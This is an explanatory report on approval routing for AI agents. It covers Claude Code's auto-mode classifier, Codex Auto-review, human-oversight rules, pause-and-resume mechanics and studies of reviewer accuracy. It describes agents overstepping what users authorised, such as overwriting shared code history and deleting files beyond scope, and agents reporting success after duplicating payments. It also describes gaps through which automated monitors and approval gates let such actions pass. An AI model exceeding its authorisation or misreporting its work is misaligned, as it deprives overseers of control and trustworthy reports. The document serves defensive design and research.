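Coding agents can take thousands of actions in a long session, so their makers sort the actions automatically. Most go ahead without review, and an automated reviewer, such as Claude Code's classifier, judges the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
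2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then a short list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix.

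Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. The main example is sending private code or passwords to an outside server. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not work around the block. It can also ask the user for permission. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If it is running unattended and can't ask, it ends the process.

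Harmless work should rarely reach these limits. In Anthropic's test on its employees' work, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, a session would need about

20 / 0.004 = 5,000

harmless actions to collect twenty denials. Real false alarms probably come in clusters, because an agent often retries something similar, but a session that reaches the limit still deserves a look.

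However, the limits count denials regardless of what is at stake. An agent that is denied three times when trying to install a program triggers a request to the user, but if it tries once to delete a live database and the reviewer approves, nobody hears about it until afterwards. A company that wants a person to decide on every deletion has to add a separate rule.

### Routing in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the computer enforces. With the usual settings, Codex can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but can't use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions within these limits run without review.

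When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, it submits a request. In Auto-review mode, the request goes to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same. Requests to control an application on the user's screen still go to the user.

A shell command that affects only project files runs unreviewed in Codex's sandbox, but goes to the reviewer in Claude Code unless a narrow rule allows it. OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results, which Anthropic's does not, and can occasionally look up missing facts itself. It can therefore check where an account number came from, but it may also read hostile text that Anthropic's reviewer would never see.

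Codex also has limits on denials. The version OpenAI documents interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example of how this routing worked inside OpenAI:

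| Actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

If a person had to approve every action, there would be 10,000 interruptions. The sandbox reduces this to 720, and Auto-review reduces it further to 3. Trębacz and colleagues call the second reduction "roughly 200x" and describe the figures as illustrative, since the ratios depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

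The snapshot measures interruptions, so it can't show whether the decisions were right. If 1 percent of the 713 approvals should have gone to a person, that would be seven actions, as many as Auto-review denied. No one reviewed the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox either. The sandbox limits the damage they can do, but an agent can still ruin a day's unsaved changes in a folder it has permission to edit.

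The proportions would also be quite different for refunds, because most of a programmer's work can stay in a sandbox until it is finished, while a refund is useful only once the company has paid it.

### From asking the user to asking a model

Until recently, the standard approach was to ask the user for approval. Codex users could either approve frequent requests or switch to full access, which removed the sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review as a third option. By the end of that month, Auto-review accounted for most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens.

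Anthropic went further on 7 August, announcing that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August unless the user or an administrator had chosen a different setting. Auto mode remained optional on the Enterprise plan, the API and cloud services, though Anthropic planned to make it the default there within about a month.

On 22 October it extended the change beyond programming. Auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans from the following week, and Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations. A model now approves actions on behalf of many people who have never written a shell command.

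Both companies argue that asking users for approval had already stopped working. Users approved nearly everything, and many had found ways to avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In Anthropic's tests, the automated reviewer caught far more planted dangerous commands than people did.

This argument is strong for people who click "approve" without reading, but weaker for those who read first. Before changing the default, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. The company also benefits commercially from agents that run longer. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

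Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. At Gusto, a payroll and software company, an engineer working on such systems switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call manually. OpenAI warns more generally that Auto-review can make mistakes and should complement good sandbox design and monitoring. Manual review depends on users recognising high-stakes work and changing the setting in time, which is easy to forget when the default rarely interrupts them.

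### What the EU requires

Some rules require a human role no matter how well the automated reviewer performs. One such rule, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, applies to systems that the Act classifies as "high-risk". Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives examples such as software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications.

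Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its decisions and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy.

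Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for uses such as policing and border control.

An automated reviewer could therefore handle routine approvals in a high-risk system, but it can't be the overseer, because Article 14 specifies "natural persons". It also can't replace either of the two people who confirm a biometric match. A company that alerts people only to sessions with three denials in a row would probably struggle to show that its human oversight was effective.

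None of this applies yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date for the main list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Singapore's framework and Microsoft's draft code

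Singapore's framework, launched in January 2026, is non-binding, according to Conventus Law. It is more specific than Article 14 about when to ask for human approval. IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints that require approval, particularly for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and to let users add their own, such as a limit on purchases. Where possible, software should enforce the approval, because an agent may stop following an instruction in its prompt.

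IMDA also accepts that people can't watch everything agents do all the time. One of its levels of human involvement requires approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. An automated reviewer can check the steps in between, and IMDA recommends using agents to monitor other agents as one safeguard. But it treats automated monitoring as an addition to human oversight, so a model's approval wouldn't satisfy a checkpoint that calls for a person. An organisation that accepted a model's approval there would be going against IMDA's advice but not breaking a law.

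Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct governs how models behave rather than the organisations that use them. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) describes it as a 37-page document intended to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other models the company hosts, and Microsoft isn't training on it yet.

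*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the code's clauses on human control. A model must never resist interruption or shutdown. Its autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and it needs renewed authorisation to continue past that point. It must bring operations with lasting effects to someone's attention before they run. It must fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code.

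The code leaves more room for an automated reviewer than the other two documents do. Bringing an operation to someone's attention isn't the same as waiting for approval, and the clause on renewed authorisation, as Hennis describes it, doesn't specify that the authorisation must come from a person. But under another clause, other AI systems have no authority by default. An automated reviewer's approval would therefore count only if the company running the model had given the reviewer that role, and a person would still have to be able to stop the work.

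| Document | What it demands of people | Status | Could an automated reviewer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Effective oversight, with power to override and stop | Law, applies from December 2027 | Routine approvals only |
| Singapore's framework | Approval at defined checkpoints | Voluntary | Only between checkpoints |
| Microsoft's draft code | Control over stopping, and authorisation to continue | Draft, for MAI models only | Perhaps, if the company gives it authority |

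### Applying the criteria to the refund

An ordinary shop refund doesn't resemble the EU's high-risk examples, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply. The requirements for human decisions come from the company's own policy, and the criteria suggest dividing the work like this:

| Step | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order and the payments | Billing agent | It changes nothing |
| Tell the customer that the company is looking into it | Billing agent | The message leaves the company but promises nothing |
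| Approve $4,800 | Manager | The amount is above $1,000 |
| Confirm the new account | Employee, by phone | A thief may have changed it, and the money would be hard to recover |
| Promise the refund to the customer | Billing agent, after both decisions | A promise is hard to take back |
| Send the payment | Payment software, after checking both decisions | A third approval would add nothing |
| Stop the refund and alert the fraud team | Billing agent | The company can easily resume a stopped refund |

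A $20 refund to an unchanged account needs none of these human decisions. An employee could check a sample of such refunds each week, as Dayos does with its tickets. If the account is new, the refund still needs the call-back, because the policy sets no minimum amount for call-backs.

Using a coding agent's automated reviewer for this without changing its rules would be a mistake. A programmer usually has authority over the files at risk, so the programmer's explicit request is a good reason to allow an action. Trębacz and colleagues therefore designed Auto-review to approve some risky actions when the user explicitly asks for them. In the refund, the user is the customer but the money is the company's, so an explicit request is a weaker reason to approve the payment. A thief could also write "Please send the $4,800 to my new account."

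Approving refunds as a class would be useful if a fault charged 300 customers twice on the same morning. The manager could approve one refund for each order on a fixed list, limited to the duplicated amount and to unchanged accounts, and set the permission to end on Friday. Customers with new accounts would still get a call. The manager should check the list carefully, because a single mistake in compiling it could produce hundreds of wrong payments.

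Agents can also conflict over a refund. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks those above a threshold. If nobody has decided which agent prevails, the support agent may keep trying until a refund gets through. Sending the conflict to the manager is slower, but the manager has the authority to settle it.

The manager may be away. When an approver can't be reached, IMDA advises denying the action by default. The customer then waits longer for the $4,800, which is annoying if the request is genuine, but the company can still pay it the next day.

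## Pausing for approval and resuming safely

A refund can easily wait a day for a manager's approval, but in that time the program running the billing agent may restart, a developer may update it, and the customer may write again. An approval gate has to stop the run before the payment, save enough to resume it later, and make sure that the payment sent is the one the manager approved.

### The sequence in OpenAI's Agents SDK

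In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can make a tool require approval every time, or only when a function returns true. For refunds, the function could test whether the amount is above $1,000. Going by OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the refund would then run like this:

1. The billing agent's model requests `create_refund` for order 5512, with $4,800 and the account ending 0418.
2. The SDK runs the developer's function first. It returns true and nobody has decided yet, so the SDK records a pending approval instead of running the tool.
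3. The run stops at the end of the turn and returns a list of "interruptions" together with its state.
4. The company's program converts the state to text, stores it in a database and sends the manager a request. The server can now shut down.
5. The manager decides. The program loads the state and marks the pending item as approved or rejected.
6. The program starts the run again from that state. The SDK runs the tool after an approval, or tells the model about a rejection.

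The list in step 3 covers every agent in the run, including agents reached through a transfer and subagents running as tools. The developer therefore needs to check only one place, but still has to write the code that contacts the manager.

### What the system has to save

The saved state includes the decisions so far, any subagent calls waiting to continue, and any context data the developer supplied. OpenAI advises against putting secrets, such as the billing agent's access token, in that context data because they would go wherever the state goes.

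The program has to supply the agent's definition again when it loads the state, and the definition may have changed. If a developer updates the refund tool that evening to take amounts in cents, the 4800 in the saved call will mean $48. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing a version marker with the state so that the program can resume each run with matching code.

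The database needs protection too. Microsoft warns developers using its Agent Framework that restoring a session from an untrusted source is equivalent to accepting untrusted input. An intruder who can edit a saved session could, for example, turn a customer's message into an instruction from the developer.

### Why a step can run twice

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps, or nodes. LangChain explains that when a node calls `interrupt()`, LangGraph saves a copy of the run's state, called a checkpoint, under a thread ID and waits. The program later resumes the run from that checkpoint by sending the manager's answer with the same thread ID.

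The `interrupt()` function stops the node by raising an exception, the mechanism Python uses for errors. The checkpoint doesn't record which line the node had reached, so LangGraph resumes by running the whole node again from its first line. When the code reaches `interrupt()` for the second time, the function returns the manager's answer and the node continues.

Suppose one node does three things:

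1. It refunds a $20 delivery charge, which needs no approval.
2. It asks the manager about the $4,800.
3. It pays the $4,800.

LangGraph pays the $20 before the pause and again after it. If the node also paused for a second question, the customer would get the $20 three times. LangChain advises putting side effects after the interrupt or, where possible, in separate nodes. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer complains that splitting nodes "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer found an internal flag that shows when a node is resuming, but it also turns on during ordinary retries.

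Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which a model writes code that calls tools, reruns code too but keeps a log of finished calls. According to Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, approval starts another run of the same code. Earlier calls return their logged results, and only the approved call and the code after it run for the first time. This would prevent the second $20 payment. But any program can crash after sending a payment but before logging it, so a log alone can't guarantee a single payment.

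### A unique key for the refund

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing beyond what the first time changed. "Set the order's status to refunded" is idempotent, but "pay $4,800" isn't. A unique key can make the payment idempotent:

1. Before the first attempt, the program creates a key such as `refund-A-91`, using the identifier of the approval request, and saves it with the state.
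2. Every attempt to pay carries this key.
3. If the payment software hasn't seen the key, it records the key with the details and pays. If it has seen the key with the same details, it returns the earlier result without paying again. If the details differ, it refuses.

The payment software has to check and record the key in one indivisible step, or two attempts arriving together could both pass the check. Using the order number alone as the key would block a legitimate second refund on the same order, while using a new random key for each attempt would let duplicate refunds through.

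Without keys, a model can still duplicate a payment even if it checks whether the first one went through before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services, over 25,930 runs. When a service had carried out a request but its reply got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56 percent. They checked, found nothing and sent another request, and then the original arrived too. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74 percent, because the models saw no error and so didn't check.

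Better checking can't solve the second problem. A late request looks exactly like a lost one until it arrives, so an agent that always retries lost requests will also retry some late ones. Li proves that checking is enough only if there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Waiting longer helps, but when delays ranged up to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking still duplicated 16 percent of the delayed actions.

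Offering a key on every write cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent overall. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1". It is therefore safer for ordinary code to create and attach the key. Li caused the faults deliberately, so duplicates should be much rarer in normal use, but they may also go unnoticed, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate.

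### Tying the approval to the exact action

A key prevents a second payment but doesn't ensure that the first one is right. While the manager is deciding, the billing agent might raise the refund to $5,200 after another message from the customer, or someone might change the bank account again. If the case file contains only "refund approved", the software may pay an amount or use an account that the manager never saw.

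Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment law requires the code a payer enters to be linked to the amount and payee the payer sees, and that changing either one invalidates the code. They argue that an approval of an agent's action should likewise cover exactly the action that runs.

A hash makes this easy to check. Like a digital signature, it is a code that depends on every character of a text, but calculating it takes no secret key. The approval record for the refund could look like this:

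| Field | Entry | Test before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A-91 | The approval system holds this record and nobody has withdrawn it |
| Action | `create_refund` | The same tool is about to run |
| Arguments | Order 5512, 4,800.00 USD, full number of the account ending 0418 | The refund is still due, and an employee has confirmed the account |
| Hash | SHA-256 hash of the action and arguments | A new hash of the call about to run is identical |
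| Requester | Billing agent, for customer 7731 | The access token names the same agent and customer |
| Approver | Manager 204 | This manager may still approve $4,800 |
| Decision | Approved on 10 March, 16:40 | The decision is an approval |
| Expiry | 11 March, 17:00 | This time hasn't passed |
| Permitted uses | One | Nobody has used it, except for a retry with the same key |

If the amount becomes $5,200 or the account changes, the hashes differ, and the software blocks the payment and sends the manager a new request. The approval includes the account number only to trigger a new request if it changes, so the call-back is still necessary.

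The software has to write the arguments in a fixed format before it calculates the hash, because "4800" and "4,800.00" produce different hashes. It also has to use the actual account number, because the hash of "the account on file" would stay the same even if that account changed.

A matching hash doesn't show that the refund is still due, because another employee may have paid it by hand at 5 p.m. LangChain advises developers to reread outside information, such as prices, stock and policy, after a long pause and before doing anything that changes it.

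Besides the action, the record in Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* includes the agent's stated reasoning, an estimate of the impact and a procedure for undoing the action, all under one hash. An investigator can then prove what the approver was told as well as what they approved.

### The order of the tests

*ADR-132* (2026), a design record for an extension to the TYPO3 content management system, describes a correct test that ran too early. The software compared the hash before it claimed the run, which prevents any other process from resuming it.

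For the refund, the fault could occur if two managers open the same request and both click "approve". The first click resumes the run, which pays the $4,800 and then stops again because the agent has proposed another refund. The second manager's click, meant for the first refund, then approves the new refund.

TYPO3 fixed this by sending the hash with each decision and comparing it only after claiming the run. If the hash is missing or out of date, the software returns the run to its waiting state and someone has to review the current request. The extension also refuses to carry out an approved change if it can't store a record of the approval. A rejection goes through even if it can't be recorded, because blocking it would leave a dangerous request open for someone else to approve.

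The software also needs a rule for when an approval counts as used. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a permission system that uses up an approval before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails. This prevents a second payment, but after a dropped connection the manager would have to decide again. A company can avoid that second decision by tying the approval to one idempotency key. The software may then retry with that key as often as necessary, since the payment software will pay only once.

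### Editing, rejecting and asking for more

Managers don't always want to answer yes or no. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* offers four decisions:

| Decision | What happens | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The tool runs as proposed | Pay $4,800 |
| Edit | The tool runs with the reviewer's arguments | Pay $4,400, because the customer kept one item |
| Reject | The tool doesn't run, and the model may get a reason | "The second charge was for a different order" |
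| Respond | The tool doesn't run, and the reviewer's text becomes its result | An answer to a tool that asks the manager questions |

After an edit, the model's history still contains the call for $4,800, so it might treat the refund as $400 short and try again. By default, LangChain adds a note that a person replaced the call and that the model should not repeat the original. LangChain still advises reviewers to make only small edits. An edit also creates a new action, so the approval record needs a new hash, and the policy checks should run again in case the new arguments break another rule.

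Rejecting and responding are easy to confuse. If the manager uses "respond" to write "No, don't pay this", the model receives the text as the result of a successful tool call and may tell the customer that the refund is on its way. LangChain warns developers not to use "respond" for refusals.

OpenAI's SDK only lets a person approve or reject a call, but the program can attach a message to a rejection. A manager who wants more information can reject the call with the message "Which of the two charges is the duplicate?" The agent can look this up and propose the refund again, as a new call that needs its own approval. Temporal, a company whose software runs long workflows, builds this exchange into the document approval example in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*. A request for changes sends the process back to an earlier point in the same workflow, which preserves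 its history.

### Several requests at once

An agent may propose a $20 refund and a $4,800 refund in the same turn. OpenAI's SDK lets the program resolve one of these requests and resume the run. That refund can go ahead, and the run pauses again for the other.

When two calls need approval, LangChain's default mode sends both in one request and requires the answers in the same order. If the program sorts the requests by amount for the manager's screen and returns the answers in that order, the manager's approval for $20 could be applied to the call for $4,800. A newer mode gives each call its own identifier. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

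When a LangGraph node contains several questions, their order also matters, because LangGraph matches stored answers to questions by position. If a developer swaps two questions while a run is waiting, LangGraph uses the answer to one for the other.

OpenAI's SDK also lets a person approve a tool for the rest of the run, and it saves this decision with the state. A manager who chooses this for the refund tool to avoid being asked twice has also approved any later refund in that run, whatever the amount.

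### When nobody answers

An approval has a timeout, which limits how long the run waits for a decision, and an expiry, which limits how long that decision remains valid.

LangGraph waits indefinitely for a decision unless the developer adds a timeout. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, the example workflow ends with a timeout result if no one responds within five minutes. That is long enough for a test, but a manager in a meeting could miss the request. The developer can change this default, and the timer survives a restart. Each decision carries the identifier of the request it answers, and the workflow ignores the decision if it doesn't match the pending request.

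Cloudflare gives a fuller example for expense claims, with a reminder after 4 hours, escalation after 24 hours and a timeout after 7 days. The reminder and the escalation only write a line to a log, so the developer has to add the code that contacts someone. The timeout example checks whether an approval came back. The basic example processes the expense without that check, so anyone copying it should add one.

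For cybersecurity work, OpenAI, like IMDA, advises refusing the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. In the refund case, the billing agent should then tell the customer about the delay.

### When permissions change during the wait

The manager who approved the refund on Monday may have left the company by Tuesday. The company could reasonably honour the approval if the manager changed jobs, since it was valid when given, but not if the manager was dismissed for fraud. Software can't easily tell these cases apart, so for a $4,800 refund it is simplest to check the manager's current permissions before paying and ask someone else to approve it if the manager no longer has them. The agent's and the customer's permissions need the same check.

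Changing the approval rule while a run is paused can let a rejected action go ahead. LangChain lets a developer write a condition that determines which tool calls need approval, and the condition runs again when the agent resumes. LangChain warns that if the condition no longer requires approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose the manager rejects the $4,800 refund, and the company raises its threshold from $1,000 to $5,000 before the run resumes. The software then pays the rejected refund. The developer can prevent this by saving the condition's result with the request instead of checking the threshold again.

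### Proving who answered

In Cloudflare's example, the approval function accepts the approver's name as ordinary text, and the button on the sample screen always sends "admin". An audit table then stores whatever name the function receives. Another example requires several approvers and rejects a second approval under the same name, but one person could approve twice by supplying two names. A real company would put a login in front of these simplified samples, but the name that the function records has to come from that login.

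For the refund, the approval system should take the manager's identity from the login and look up how much that manager may approve. It should also reject the approval if the manager is the customer. The message that resumes the run is no stronger proof than any other relayed approval. When a separate system handles approvals, LangChain advises treating that message only as a sign that the person has returned, and checking the decision in the approval system.

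Kodathala and colleagues go further and argue that someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval. In their design, a separate gateway stores the proposed call and shows it on the manager's phone, which signs a code that includes the hash. The gateway then runs the stored call, so the agent cannot alter it. But in their experiments, the phone added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. The phone should add more protection if an attacker takes over that computer.

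### What the platforms leave to the developer

| | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangGraph | Temporal's agent example | Cloudflare Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the run continues | At the pending call | At the start of the interrupted node | At the wait | After the approval step |
| What identifies the request | The pending item | Thread ID, with an interrupt ID or position | Workflow and request IDs | Workflow ID |
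| Built-in answers | Approve, or reject with a message | Any value; LangChain adds its four decisions | Approve or reject, with a reason | Approve, or reject with a reason |
| If nobody answers | The developer decides | Waits indefinitely | Ends after 5 minutes by default | Stops waiting after the time the developer sets |
| Who checks the approver's authority | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |

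Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent frameworks and libraries, including the first two in the table. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which they could measure whether an approval stayed tied to its action, three passed, one passed in part and four failed. OpenAI's SDK rejected a resumed run whose arguments had changed, while LangGraph ran whatever arguments were in the saved state. In five mechanisms, including both of these, restoring an older copy of the state let the same approval work twice. A developer using either framework therefore still needs a single-use check in the payment software.

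The audit covers documented default behaviour, and a careful developer can close many of these gaps. None of the frameworks produced a signed approval that an outsider could verify, which would matter if the refund had to pass through another company's payment service. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft from August, proposes a format for such an approval.

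## How well people and automated reviewers judge requests

A signed approval proves that the manager agreed to pay $4,800, but not that the manager would have noticed a problem. Several studies in 2026 measured how often people, or models reviewing in their place, notice bad requests. People mostly miss bad requests because they stop looking closely. Models tend to identify the danger but treat it as something the user has permitted.

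### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode.

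The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

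Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so those commands were apparently harder for people too.

The result is much worse if the person can overrule the model. If auto mode had sent every command it blocked to the tester, and the tester had decided as before, only 137 commands, or 13 percent, would have stayed blocked. People would presumably take more care over a request that a model had already blocked, but the study didn't test this.

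The testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline, called approval fatigue, also makes a $5 review of a $4,800 refund harder to justify. Earlier, we estimated that review is worth its cost if at least 0.2 percent of refunds are wrong, assuming the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. That threshold rises to 0.8 percent if the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of them, and to 2 percent if the reviewer catches 5 percent.

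Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to protect and little idea which files mattered. The main comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The gap is so wide that auto mode would very likely still beat a hurried user, but 13.6 percent is not a good estimate of how well a manager who knows the company's customers would do.

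### What an approval rate shows

In normal use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, though an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic reads the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't prove this. If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. OpenAI's Auto-review, a model that doesn't get tired, approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The 97 percent rate is worrying mainly because people in the experiment noticed so little while approving requests.

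The much higher rejection rate for plans, 39 percent, suggests that what people review matters. A plan is about what the user wanted, and users see it before the work starts, when changing direction is easy. A permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of a single command, whose purpose may be hard to see. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because users also reject plans when they want the work done differently.

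Reviewers can also be asked to approve something between a single command and a whole job. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming an agent's work at intermediate points with confirming it only at the end. Intermediate confirmation cut completion time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. The experiment did not measure safety. Still, it would make sense to ask the manager about the refund once, after billing has identified the duplicate charge, rather than at every lookup.

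### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had consented. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, such as for deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level tested.

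Users chose their own setting rather than being randomly assigned one, so those who approve manually may work on different projects or use the agent differently.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in

0.01 × 6.3% = 0.063%

of all manual sessions and

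0.03 × 2.4% = 0.072%

of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. These flagging rates are invented, and Anthropic doesn't give the real ones. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is much better evidence.

### What automated reviewers miss

Anthropic measured a 0.4 percent false alarm rate for auto mode. It also tested auto mode on 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent understood the goal but went beyond what the user would have approved. Auto mode missed 17 percent of these cases.

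With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test can't include actions that everyone overlooked.

The miss rate is partly a result of interrupting people less. Auto mode's quick first decision alone missed only 6.6 percent of overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. The slower second review nearly eliminated these false alarms but let more overeager actions through.

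Even if auto mode wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, most of the actions it blocks may be harmless. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, it would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed all 48 would see five false alarms for every real problem and might start dismissing the alerts.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of the actions it should have denied in synthetic overeagerness cases. They used synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review missed 9.7 percent and auto mode missed 17 percent, but these figures don't show that Auto-review is better, because the two companies used different cases. Adversarial testing has found weaknesses in both reviewers, and neither company treats its reviewer as a guarantee.

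### When vague consent passes for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code, which the user never mentioned. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as lasting permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

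A model reviewing refunds could make the same mistake. A manager who writes "Please get this customer sorted today" wants the problem solved, but hasn't approved a payment to an account that someone changed yesterday.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, and often made the requests ambiguous on purpose. The automated reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the task's answer key allowed.

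Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. Neither the reviewer nor a person who saw only the same request could have identified that restriction.

The team then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

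| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, although fewer misses usually mean more false alarms. Using a stronger model with the original requests didn't reliably help. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models did judge risk and intention better in OpenAI's own tests. The two results are compatible because a stronger model may recognise danger better but still can't apply a rule it hasn't been given.

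Some of the remaining misses had other causes. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and a reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't tell whose job it is. In a test of nine models that were given the rules, the miss rate for such commands fell from 60 to 4 percent when the models could see the tool results. Hiding tool results from Anthropic's classifier therefore makes such commands harder for it to judge.

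Codex's reviewer rated 16 of 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved them anyway because the harm seemed limited. A company should block any unauthorised refund, however small.

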